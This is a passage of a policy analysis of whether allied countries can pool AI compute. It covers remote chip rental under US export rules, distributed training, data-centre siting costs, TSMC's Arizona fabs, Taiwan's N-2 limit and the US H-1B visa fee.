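Customers in allied countries have the easier option of renting time on chips without moving them. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. The law firm Wiley explains this position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* and adds that the November rule narrows it without abandoning it. A company in Lisbon can therefore generally rent chips in Virginia to train or run a model without an export licence. The practical limits are the price, the provider's terms and how much capacity is available.

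Before the November rule, Chinese companies could rent chips in Malaysia or Singapore that no one could legally ship to China without a licence. Now a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the site will provide significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials decide these applications case by case.

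"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. That is roughly 690 to 860 H200 chips, based on the performance band that covers the H200. For comparison, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 newer and faster chips by December 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. An ordinary business customer could stay under the threshold, but a company that wants to train a large model could not.

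The control also applies when a data centre changes customers. An operator that bought chips to serve Thai banks needs a licence if it later sells that much capacity to a Chinese company. Data centres that did so before the rule appeared have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

These conditions create work for data centres in partner countries even if they have few Chinese customers. An operator has to find out who ultimately owns each client, since a start-up registered in Singapore may belong to a holding company whose parent is in Shenzhen. It must also add up use across linked sites. If a Chinese-owned customer rents 500 H200s in Kuala Lumpur and another 500 in Jakarta, neither site exceeds the threshold alone, but together they do if they are networked to work as one. Morrison Foerster suggest that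 operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing power that serves these customers from the rest.

A small operator in Malaysia can't spread the cost of such checks over many customers, as large cloud companies can, and it may also need a licence for the chips themselves. Both effects favour American providers, so the rule could shift the region's future compute towards American ownership. Garekar also sees a risk of the rule ending Southeast Asia's data-centre boom.

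The effect on the usable total is harder to predict. A tally by location includes chips in Singapore or Malaysia as partner compute even when Alibaba or ByteDance is renting them, so some earlier totals were too high. If other customers replace the Chinese ones, the coalition will gain capacity it had already counted as its own. But operators may cancel new sites because they have lost their largest customers, and the coalition would then lose capacity it was expecting.

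### Can one training run span several countries?

Remote access works well when a project fits inside one data centre. A harder case, from the previous section, is a training run that needs 80 units of compute when two countries have 50 each. They could complete it without shipping chips if their data centres trained the model together and wasted no more than a fifth of their combined capacity.

In the usual training method, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different batches of data. After every step they combine their results so the copies stay identical. If the model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each takes up two bytes, each site has to send 200 gigabytes per exchange. Over a link of 100 gigabits a second, this takes 16 seconds. If calculating each step takes 10 seconds, the chips will be idle more than 60 percent of the time.

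Exchanging less often removes most of the wait. With one exchange every 100 steps, the chips would work for 1,000 seconds and wait for 16. Distance adds little delay, because a signal can travel the 11,000 kilometres between Virginia and Tokyo in well under a tenth of a second. But chips that share the work on a single copy of the model need to stay close together, because they pass results back and forth many times within each step.

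But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and combining copies that have drifted too far may produce a worse model. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that small models trained with a method called DiLoCo could tolerate hundreds of steps between exchanges. Douillard and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, then had the sites exchange one part of the model at a time, in compressed form, while training continued. They needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth to reach similar quality with models of up to a few billion parameters.

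Larger examples followed. In 2026, Google DeepMind reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In 2025, the start-up Prime Intellect used volunteers' chips around the world to improve INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. This kind of training is easier to divide because distant chips can generate the attempts and send back mostly text.

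Google trained its frontier Gemini 2.5 models across multiple data centres, according to its 2025 technical report. Google owns the chips and runs the network between the sites, so this shows that a large training run can span several data centres under one owner. The experiments with slow links show that the network is becoming less of an obstacle, but they used much smaller models. No one has yet publicly shown a frontier model trained jointly by companies in two allied countries.

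Such a project would also depend on trust, because each site usually holds a full copy of the model in these methods. The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to send the parameters of the most powerful closed models abroad, with exceptions for favoured destinations, but the November rule removed that control. An American company now faces fewer legal obstacles to placing a copy in an allied data centre, but it would still need to be confident that no one there would steal it.

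### Chips need a place to run

Chips can be flown anywhere, but to provide computing power they need a building, permits, cooling and a large supply of electricity, none of which can be shipped overseas. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to see how much these local conditions matter.

The model estimates the value of an imaginary 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Finland, the United Arab Emirates, India, South Korea and Australia. Each site uses the same Nvidia Blackwell equipment, and its owner pays for it out of existing cash flow. The estimate includes costs, taxes and revenue over 12 years, plus what the business would be worth afterwards. The model averages the results for two ways of getting power, a grid connection and temporary gas turbines on the site.

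In the United States such a data centre is worth about $10 billion over its life. A year's delay takes away about $550 million of this, or 5.5 percent. The detailed results put the delay beside other setbacks:

| Change at a US site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
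| 20 percent tariff on servers, with 60 percent of it passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

Delay is expensive because a site of this size can earn nearly $200 million a month once it is fully running. The owner still receives most of that money, but later, when it is worth less. Differences in building costs matter much less. Chips and other computing equipment make up roughly 70 to 80 percent of the initial investment and cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land or labour saves only a little.

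The ten countries build at very different speeds. In the model, the time from project approval to first operation is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Individual projects vary even more. The first phase of OpenAI's Abilene site had power in 13 months, while the American company Colt needed six years from buying the land to open a smaller site in Mumbai. The European Commission was still preparing its call for AI gigafactory proposals when Abilene was already running.

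Grid connections are often the slowest part. In South Korea, more than half of recent grid upgrades have fallen behind schedule, and one major transmission line is eight years late. In the United States, new power plants that applied to join the grid faced a median wait of 30 months for approval in 2024 and then another 35 months before they began commercial operation. Large transformers, most of them imported, take more than two years to arrive in North America.

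Allies could supply power for chips that American companies cannot run at home. If American projects took a year longer than the model assumes, the United States would fall from second place to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, India and Canada. An American company with chips but no power at home might then do better to install them in Finland or Canada, which the November rule does not affect. Moving chips that would otherwise sit in a warehouse raises the combined usable computing power, even though the number of chips stays the same.

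Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge important limits in their model. Much of the relevant information is confidential, so they had to rely mainly on public data, and they think the trends are more reliable than any single figure. The construction times leave out early planning and the year or so that a site needs to reach full capacity. They are also for a fairly favourable location within each country, such as Texas in the United States. The Emirates' first-place ranking does not account for the war with Iran. In a scenario with a prolonged conflict, the country drops to sixth.

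Demand can matter more than any factor in the table. A 5 percent rise in revenue would increase the value of an American site by about 8.5 percent, more than a year's delay would reduce it. The model measures returns to an investor, so the $550 million is not an estimate of what the coalition loses when a data centre opens late. A government might accept a lower return to have compute on its own soil, and the public could lose more from a delayed hospital system than the data centre's owner would.

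The construction times bear more directly on the allied total. By the model's estimates, a German project approved today would begin operating about a year and a half later than an American one. Germany can import the chips without an American licence, but over the next two years it can install them only at existing sites or at projects already well under way.

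## Can allies share chip factories and chipmaking equipment?

No country in the coalition makes a leading AI chip alone, and a chip's parts have usually crossed several allied borders before it reaches a data centre. Countries can benefit from an ally's factory without the ally giving it up. The factories themselves are much harder to share than their output. TSMC took more than four years to bring its first Arizona fab from announcement to volume production, and its first packaging plant there is still in early construction.

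### One chip, several countries

Nvidia designs the processors it sells to American cloud companies with software from firms such as America's Synopsys and Germany's Siemens, then sends the designs to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, layer by layer, using lithography machines, which project the patterns with light. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on these machines. Japanese companies lead in ultra-pure materials and some other critical machinery. Samsung and SK Hynix supply memory from South Korea. TSMC then joins the processor and the memory in a single unit, a step called advanced packaging. Across the wider supply chain, Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts more than 50 points where one region has over 65 percent of the world market.

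This chain is the best evidence against the objection to allied totals. The American buyer can't run TSMC's fabs or build ASML's machines, yet it gets a chip that depends on both. Suppose five countries each perform a different stage of the work and can each handle 100 chips a year. None of them could finish a chip without trade, but by trading they can finish 100 a year, as many as one country that had all five stages at home.

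The example also shows how an allied total can mislead even when trade works well. Five successive stages that can each handle 100 chips produce 100 chips, not 500. If the Korean stage can handle only 60, the coalition makes 60. Adding up sales also overstates output. If a fab charges $20, a memory maker charges $15, and Nvidia sells the finished product for $100, total sales are $135, but the customer has received only $100 worth of chips.

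American strength in AI chips therefore belongs partly to the allies, because it depends on foreign manufacturers and on suppliers in Asia and Europe that have no substitute, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. Rhodium compares China with a bloc of the G7 countries, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. It finds that only China has a credible path to becoming highly self-sufficient across all of AI technology. Leaving the allies out of the American total for chips would be a bigger mistake than including them.

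### Why one fab cannot replace another

Two fabs may deliver very different numbers of chips even if they can process the same number of wafers a month, which is how analysts often compare them. One reason is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If 80 out of 100 chips work at one fab and 40 out of 100 work at another, the second fab needs twice as many wafers to fill the same order.

The two fabs may also use different processes. A process is the full recipe for making a chip, and TSMC's recent generations, from oldest to newest, are N4, N3, N2 and A14. Designers fit each chip to a particular process, so if TSMC is full, a customer can't send the same files to Samsung. The customer's engineers would first have to rework and retest the design. Spare capacity in South Korea therefore adds little to what a TSMC customer can get this year.

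New equipment crosses allied borders fairly easily. TSMC announced in 2022 that its equipment for Arizona would come from suppliers including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML and ASM in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. But once the machines are in place, it can take up to a year to qualify the production lines and raise output before a fab can fill orders, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025).

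Much of that work depends on experience. Liao (2026), in *Chip competition is getting fierce*, argues that TSMC's real strength is that it combines customers' needs, process controls, equipment, packaging and high yields in one system, which may be the hardest in the world to copy. AmCham Taiwan's *2026 semiconductor position paper* (2026) points to Taiwan's closely integrated suppliers, steady energy and skilled workers. A foreign government can pay for a building and machines, but it can't also buy connections that took decades to build.

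Skilled staff are scarce even in Taiwan. About 5,000 people a year finish semiconductor-related master's or doctoral degrees there, and the science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, told legislators in December 2026 that this was not enough. The premier, Cho Jung-tai, added that Taiwan could not supply all the staff for TSMC's plants abroad. TSMC's co-chief operating officer, Y.J. Mii, also sees a shortage of management skills for the overseas plants (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii*).

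### TSMC's plants in Arizona

TSMC chose Phoenix, Arizona, for its first advanced American fab in 2020 and planned to spend $12 billion. The plan has since grown to $265 billion. In December 2026 the site looked like this:

| Plant | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | N4 | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Fab 2 | N3 | Building finished in 2025; volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
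| Fab 3 | N2 and A16 | Equipment due from September 2027; volume production by the end of the decade |
| Fab 4 | N2 and A16 | Site preparation under way by July 2026 |
| Fab 5 | Not announced | Construction began on 4 December 2026; no production date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | In early construction |

Most of these dates come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) gives the dates for the third and fourth fabs. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, named the fourth fab's processes on an earnings call in April 2025.

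Only one of the five fabs is producing chips in volume. Apple says this fab will supply more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026. That is less than it sounds because a phone or watch contains several chips, and the figure doesn't show what share of Apple's supply comes from Arizona.

TSMC expects its Arizona campus to produce tens of thousands of wafers a month. Even at 50,000 a month, or 600,000 a year, the campus would make only about 3.5 percent of the more than 17 million wafers TSMC could produce worldwide in 2025. Its share of advanced production would be higher, because the worldwide total includes wafers made with many older processes.

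The site does show that Taiwan's manufacturing methods can work elsewhere. Yields at the first fab are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*, and Chen reported in July that the fab was contributing to TSMC's profits. But TSMC moved these methods to its own plant over several years, using its own staff and suppliers, and a rival with the same building would have found this harder.

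In July 2025 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said chips made in Arizona cost between 5 and 20 percent more than those made in Taiwan. The effect on the final price may be small. If manufacturing made up a tenth of what a customer pays for an AI processor, a 20 percent increase in that cost would add only 2 percent to the price.

Packaging is a bigger gap. Arizona can make the wafers for AI processors, but chips that need TSMC's advanced packaging have to be shipped across the Pacific until the company's Arizona packaging plants open. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) gives 2028 as the reported opening date. Before then, a blockade of Taiwan could leave Arizona with wafers that no one can package into AI processors in large numbers.

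Announced investment is a poor guide to actual chipmaking capacity. At the December ceremony, President Trump put TSMC's investment at $365 billion, but the company clarified that it was still $265 billion, including the $100 billion added in July. By early July, Taiwan's government had approved $44 billion for TSMC's American subsidiary, about a sixth of the plan, according to a report by Taiwan's national news agency, CNA, *經部投審司：核准台積電增資美國子公司200億美元建晶圓廠* (2026). For the next two years, the American part of the allied total should include the fab that is already running, some output from the second fab late in the period, and very little else.

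### Taiwan's unwritten limit

Taiwan's government wants TSMC's newest processes to stay at home. Officials call their current policy "N-2", meaning that plants abroad may use only processes at least two generations behind the newest one in Taiwan. The policy has changed several times:

- Taiwan once required a gap of two generations, but later let companies decide for themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese govt clears TSMC to make 2nm chips abroad*.
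- In April 2025 the legislature tightened the law on foreign investment, and the premier linked the change to a gap of one generation, as heise online's *Now official* reports.
- Officials then returned to two generations, which Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* describes as much stricter.

No law sets the gap. Article 22 of Taiwan's Statute for Industrial Innovation, as published by the Ministry of Economic Affairs, does not mention process generations. It requires companies to get approval before they invest abroad in certain countries, industries or technologies, or above a certain amount. The ministry can refuse or attach conditions if an investment affects national security, harms economic development, interferes with treaty obligations or comes from a company with a serious unresolved labour dispute. It can also later order a company to correct a problem or withdraw.

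It was also unclear at first how the ministry would use these powers. In November 2025 a lawyer, Chen Yen-po, said the ministry had not yet updated its detailed regulations, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan urged to tighten outbound FDI rules amid rising geopolitical tensions* (2025). He thought most of TSMC's foreign investments outside China were still largely unregulated.

Wu confirmed in the legislature on 8 December 2026 that N-2 is not written down and called it a consensus with the industry, according to 報新聞's *N-2原則未明文化 吳誠文：明年下半年進1.4奈米* (2026). His council has a representative on TSMC's board, and he said that the lead fab for every advanced process would always be in Taiwan. Liu Shu-pin, the opposition legislator who questioned him, objected that without a legal basis or penalties, companies could move their technology out if Taiwan became unstable.

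The second Arizona fab, due to start making N3 chips in the second half of 2027, will test the limit. Wu argued that it would comply because Taiwan would already have moved on to the 1.4-nanometre generation, A14. But TSMC (2026) told its shareholders in June that volume production of A14 would begin in 2028. Until then, its newest generation in volume production will be N2, only one ahead of N3. Officials could count A16 as a separate generation, which would put Taiwan two ahead, but TSMC describes A16 as an extension of the N2 family.

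The government has been flexible so far. In March 2026 it approved N3 for TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, where Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* (2026) reports a planned capacity of 15,000 wafers a month from 2028. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reports that the cabinet again promised to keep the most advanced technology at home after TSMC announced its extra $100 billion for Arizona in July. Analysts should treat N-2 as a political constraint that can slow TSMC's plans, and be wary of using it to forecast exactly which process will run in Arizona in 2030.

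Even without the policy, TSMC would have good commercial reason to start a new process in Taiwan, near its main research teams. All five fabs that were due to start volume production of N2 in 2026 are in Taiwan, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC sees 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028* (2026) reports that the company expects its N2 capacity to almost triple in two years.

The limit matters most to foreign buyers if Taiwan's output stops. Even then, a fab two generations behind can make the wafers for powerful AI chips, because TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell processors on a 4-nanometre-class process.

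### Tariffs, subsidies and a trade deal

Other governments are trying to get fabs built on their own territory. The January 2026 trade and investment deal between the United States and Taiwan provides for $250 billion in direct investment by Taiwanese companies in semiconductors and other industries, and another $250 billion to bring more of the supply chain to America, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

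The $500 billion total overstates the investment in new fabs. Liu described the second $250 billion as Taiwanese government guarantees for financing. These make borrowing easier, but nothing is built until a company takes out a loan and spends the money. The direct investment also covers industries other than chips.

Tariffs could also move orders to American factories. The January 2026 tariff on some advanced chips exempts those for American data centres, so it gives the centres' owners little reason to change suppliers. A broader tariff at the same 25 percent rate would give them one. Lisa Su's estimate implies that a chip costing $100 from Taiwan would cost $105 to $120 from Arizona. The tariff would raise the price of the Taiwanese chip to $125, making Arizona cheaper throughout that range. But the tariff could also apply to Arizona chips that come back from packaging in Taiwan, unless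 the rules exempted them.

Subsidies cover part of the extra cost. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip manufacturing incentives, and the government awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for its fabs in Arizona. Japan has promised up to about 1.2 trillion yen for TSMC's two fabs in Kumamoto. South Korea relies more on tax credits, which mainly benefit Samsung and SK Hynix.

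Europe has found it harder to coordinate its spending on chip factories. The European Chips Act of 2023 aims to raise the European Union's share of world production from about 10 percent to 20 percent by 2030. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, the Act has mobilised more than €43 billion, but mostly through separate national policies. Germany offered Intel over €10 billion for an advanced fab that the company later cancelled. France and Italy backed a large plant at Crolles for intermediate technologies, Spain launched a €12 billion programme, and the Netherlands concentrated on protecting ASML. Total investment has reached only about €80 billion, and each euro of public money has attracted much less private investment than in the United States or Japan.

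### Duplication or insurance?

These policies look wasteful if the aim is to make as many chips as possible for the money. Each new site needs its own suppliers and trained staff, and governments bid against one another for the same few companies. Governments may also pay for the wrong chips. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductor Nationalism and the Global Chip Supply Chain* criticises the CHIPS Act for doing little about the older, cheaper chips whose shortage had stopped production of cars and household appliances.

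Customers will buy the new fabs' output while demand is this strong, although the same money might have produced more in Taiwan. *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) describes an unprecedented expansion. *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that TSMC moved its second Arizona fab forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027 at the urging of American customers who wanted more capacity sooner.

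Supporters of the subsidies can also defend the extra cost as insurance. Suppose the allies need 100 wafers a year at one unit each, and making 20 of them in Arizona costs 15 percent more. The allies pay 3 extra units a year. If Taiwan's output stopped for a year, they would still have those 20 wafers. If each missing wafer would cost its users 10 units in lost work, the 20 wafers would prevent a loss of 200 units. The extra cost would be worth paying if the yearly chance of such a stoppage were above 1.5 percent.

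These invented numbers show why the packaging plant matters so much. If Arizona's wafers still need packaging in Taiwan, the allies pay the 3 units every year and get nothing back in a crisis. A subsidy that moves only one stage of production may add plenty of peacetime output but almost no resilience. The case for the Arizona plants as insurance will be much stronger after 2028 than it is now.

European subsidies are harder to defend on these grounds. Intel never built its planned German fab, so it gives no protection. The plant at Crolles may help carmakers through a shortage of simpler chips, but it can't replace TSMC's supply of advanced processors.

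### Who gets scarce memory and packaging?

When demand exceeds supply, companies usually decide who waits. Packaging has been one of the main bottlenecks for AI chips. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how TSMC is turning sugarcane fields around the small city of Taibao into one of the world's largest packaging sites. Memory is scarce too. In October 2025, SK Hynix said customers had already committed to buying all the memory it would make in 2026.

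Large customers reserve capacity well in advance. Some also pay before delivery, which helps the supplier finance a new production line and gives the customer a claim on its output. Suppose TSMC can package 100 units a month, Nvidia has reserved 60 and other American companies have reserved 30. A Japanese developer that needs 20 can get at most 10, even if Japan and Taiwan have good relations. It may still be able to rent time on the American companies' chips, but those companies would set the price.

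A buyer also has to secure each part separately. If the Japanese developer has a contract for 20 processors but enough memory for only 10, it will get 10 working units. Big companies can afford to reserve every part early, so scarcity tends to favour large American cloud companies and chip designers over smaller allied buyers. The smaller buyers therefore get far fewer working units than the capacity of the allied factories suggests.

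Governments mostly influence the queue by excluding some customers. In November 2026, after new American rules, TSMC suspended some advanced orders from Chinese chip designers, according to AsiaOne's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Other customers can use the capacity this frees. The January rule also affects the order of the queue by giving American buyers priority over Chinese ones.

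In an emergency, governments could go further. The US Defense Production Act lets Washington require companies in the United States to fill defence orders before others. Washington could therefore claim wafers from a fab in Arizona, but not from one in Hsinchu. Even if the wafers are identical, a fab's location determines which government can put its own orders first, so a total of allied capacity leaves out one advantage of moving fabs.

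The Elcano Royal Institute expects members of Pax Silica to have priority over other customers in a disruption. That priority would depend on politics, because the group's founding declaration is not binding and creates no new instruments. Taiwan, where most of the scarce advanced chip packaging takes place, is only a guest of the group.

### When one link fails

Allies that specialize in different parts of chipmaking can make more together than they could alone, but losing one country can stop production in the rest. Taiwan adds little to the coalition's economic output, but losing it would stop most production of leading AI processors. American designs, Dutch machines and Korean memory would then be of little immediate use.

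Taiwan is the extreme case, but there are others. If a region that supplies 65 percent of an essential material stops exporting, the remaining producers can cover only 35 percent of normal needs at first. Once stocks run out, chip output could fall by up to 65 percent, even if every fab still worked. With 50 such chokepoints, each with an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, the chance of a year without a failure would be only about 60 percent.

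Some of these points lie outside the coalition. China mines 69 percent of the world's rare earths and refines almost 90 percent, according to the Elcano Royal Institute. In 2023 China put export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. The institute expects some dependence on Chinese refining to last at least another decade, even if the allies build alternatives.

A refusal by an ally is less likely, because it would usually hurt the country that refused. If the Netherlands stopped sending ASML's machines to Taiwan, ASML would lose one of its main customers, and Dutch companies would eventually run short of advanced chips themselves. This mutual dependence also gives each government bargaining power. Park (2026) notes in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States can't slow China's progress much without the allies that make memory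 and chipmaking equipment. But mutual dependence offers no protection against an earthquake or a blockade that leaves Taiwan unable to supply its allies.

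## Can skilled people work across allied borders?

Leading AI researchers can usually move between allied countries if an employer wants them enough. The crews who install machines in a new factory often can't move at short notice, even for a few months. Engineers fall in between, and a dispute over the main US work visa has changed their prospects several times since September 2025. People who can't move can still work for a foreign company from home, but this has drawbacks.

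### Researchers, engineers and technicians

Perhaps a few thousand people worldwide count as leading AI researchers. The United States offers them the O-1 visa for people of "extraordinary ability", which has no annual limit, and the legal costs are small compared with their pay. Their employment contracts can restrict their moves more than visas do. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had barred some staff in Britain from joining a competitor for up to a year after leaving.

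Engineers are far more numerous, and many enter the United States on the H-1B visa, which lets employers hire foreigners for jobs that require a degree. Congress limits most companies to a combined 85,000 new H-1Bs a year, but universities and non-profit or government research organisations are exempt.

Professionals from some allied countries have their own route to working in the United States. Canadians and Mexicans can do so under the North American trade agreement, with no annual cap. Australia has 10,500 reserved visas a year and Singapore 5,400. Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have no such route, so their engineers have to compete for an H-1B visa unless they qualify for one for company transfers or for the staff of foreign investors.

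Technicians build and run the fabs and data centres. Many have no degree, which rules out the US H-1B visa. An equipment specialist may also be needed in Arizona in March and Kumamoto in June. In 2023 TSMC blamed a shortage of skilled installers for delays at its first Arizona fab and tried to bring in experienced workers from Taiwan. A local pipefitters' union asked members of Congress to oppose the visas.

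### Where AI researchers train and work

The best-known data on leading researchers come from the *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, which the think tank MacroPolo published in 2024. It covers researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and treats them as roughly the top fifth of the field. It defines a researcher's country of origin as the one where they earned their first degree, so a Korean who went to college in Boston counts as American.

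By this definition, 47 percent of the researchers came from China and 18 percent from the United States. But 42 percent worked in the United States and only 28 percent in China. Of those at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China, 37 percent in the United States and 25 percent elsewhere.

That last group includes Indians and Iranians as well as Germans and Koreans, so the allies supplied at most a quarter of the top researchers in the United States, fewer than China did. American visa policy towards Chinese citizens may matter more to the coalition's AI research than its policy towards allied citizens.

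So far, most of these Chinese researchers seem to have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 of them who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still in the United States in 2025. But Stanford's *AI Index* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, including a drop of 80 percent in the latest year. A country can still have many researchers years after few new ones arrive, so MacroPolo's 2022 figures probably overstate the strength of America's current position.

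Counts of ordinary engineers use broader definitions. LinkedIn counts members who list AI skills or hold an AI job, so its data depend on how people describe themselves. Official American statistics don't separate AI from other technical work. Forum Together's *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program* (2026) reports that foreign-born people made up 22 percent of US workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2024. Temporary visa holders earned 38 percent of American doctorates in science and engineering, and about three quarters of such graduates were still in the country five years later.

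### One migrant, several headcounts

Suppose a researcher was born in Seoul, took her doctorate in Toronto and works in London for Google DeepMind. An analyst could count her in South Korea by birthplace, in Canada by training, in Britain by workplace, or in the United States by the headquarters of her employer's parent company.

Each method gives a correct world total if the analyst applies it to every country. But each government tends to prefer the method that makes its own country look strong, and national reports that use different methods can't be reliably added together. South Korea, Canada, Britain and the United States could each count this researcher, and the allied total would then include her four times.

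The same mistake can distort a comparison with China. Of every 100 researchers in MacroPolo's sample, about 16 earned their first degree in China and worked in the United States. An analyst who counts America's researchers by workplace and China's by origin gets 42 and 47, a total of 89. But the 16 are in both figures, so the two groups together contain only about 73 people.

Counting people by the country where they work is generally the best starting point for a usable total, because it shows where they can contribute now. Citizenship still matters for secret work and for predicting who might leave.

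### The $100,000 visa

Before September 2025, employers typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 in H-1B visa fees, according to Reuters' *What are H-1B visas for skilled workers and what changes loom?* (2026). On 19 September 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation adding a $100,000 fee for new workers coming from abroad. The fee did not apply to renewals or to most people already in the country, including foreign students at American universities. The administration said employers were using the programme to replace Americans and hold down wages.

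Opponents sued in several courts. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., upheld the fee against a challenge from the US Chamber of Commerce. But on 8 June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Boston struck it down in a case brought by 20 states. Sorokin ruled that the president can restrict the entry of foreigners, but that this fee was a tax that Congress had not authorised. The government could keep collecting the fee for a few more weeks while it asked an appeals court to suspend the ruling. The appeals court refused on 24 July (National Law Review, *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds*, 2026).

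A month later the administration tried another legal route. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a $103,265 charge through the ordinary rule-making process, and justified it as a way to recover the cost of running the immigration system. At 85,000 petitions a year, the charge would raise about $8.8 billion annually.

The amounts are similar, but the two fees would fall on different employers:

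| Who is hired | September 2025 fee | August 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer in Munich, by a company in Texas | $100,000 | $103,265 |
| A German graduate of an American university, by the same company | None | $103,265 |
| A researcher in Munich, by an American university | $100,000 | None |

On 18 September 2026, Trump extended the original proclamation until 21 September 2027, even though the government could not enforce it. A federal judge in California has since also thrown out the policies that put the fee into effect, because the agencies had not followed rule-making procedures, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*. In mid-October the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, still described the first fee as blocked and the second as a proposal, according to IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026).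 The first fee could return if the government wins its appeal.

How much this matters for the allied total depends heavily on whether the coalition includes India. Jacob (2026), in *Trump extends USD 100,000 H-1B visa payment requirement for another year*, reports that people born in India received 71 percent of approved H-1B petitions in fiscal 2024 and people born in China 11.7 percent. People born everywhere else, including all of America's treaty allies, received the remaining 17 percent or so. If India is a member, as it is in Campbell and Doshi's version, the H-1B is the main channel for moving engineers within the coalition; otherwise it mostly brings in talent from outside.

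### Who is priced out?

The $100,000 H-1B visa fee did not stop the best-funded AI companies from seeking foreign staff. *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn’t flinch at Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa fee* (Munis, 2026) compares certified H-1B applications in the first quarter of 2026 with those a year earlier. Nvidia's rose by 19 percent to about 765, OpenAI's more than tripled, and Anthropic's went from roughly 10 to nearly 60. Applications fell sharply at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sponsor far more foreign workers, and fell less at Meta and Apple.

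The figures don't quite support Munis's conclusion that the AI companies are paying the fee. Nvidia's count includes promotions and transfers, which required no fee, and a company could avoid the fee by hiring people already in the United States. Jacob reports that employers paid it for only a little over 700 petitions in the first year. OpenAI and Anthropic were also growing fast and might have filed more applications anyway.

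The split is still plausible, given how much each kind of company would pay. If the fee had applied to all of Anthropic's 60 or so applications, the company would have owed about $6 million, which is very little for a leading AI developer. A company that brings in 2,000 engineers from abroad would owe $200 million, and it can more easily hire them in an office overseas.

The employers least able to pay the fee were outside the technology industry or at its edges. Bloomberg Government's *Congress’ Taxing Power Key to Trump Loss on $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) found that the fee had effectively blocked H-1B hiring at hospitals, universities and schools. According to the Congressional Research Service, new petitions for workers abroad from employers exempt from the annual H-1B cap fell by 91 percent in the first eight months. These employers include universities and research institutes, where many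 AI researchers begin their careers. Forum Together presents the 91 percent as a drop in H-1B petitions from abroad in general, but it covers only the exempt employers.

Among companies, the fee changed who got visas more than how many people got them. Entries for the annual lottery fell 38 percent, from 343,981 to 211,600, but were still more than enough to fill all 85,000 places. Bloomberg Government's *Workers’ H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* cites law firms that said well over half of their clients' entries had succeeded in many cases, compared with about one in three in earlier years. An AI company that could afford the fee, or didn't owe it, therefore had a better chance of getting the engineer it wanted.

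The US lottery for H-1B work visas now favours higher pay. Since February 2026, a job at the highest of four official wage levels gets four entries and a job at the lowest gets one. The level depends on how the salary compares with local pay for the same occupation, so the same salary may get more entries in Ohio than in San Francisco. New graduates generally do worse than experienced staff, even if they have unusual skills.

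Other changes could shrink the supply of those graduates. The administration tightened the rules on student internships in August 2026, and universities including Harvard and MIT paused some approvals. The administration is also considering a fee of about $100,000 for the temporary work permits that let foreign students stay after their degrees. Forum Together notes that many H-1B workers first get American experience on these permits. A fee on them would affect even a company that recruits only on American campuses.

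### When the work goes to the people

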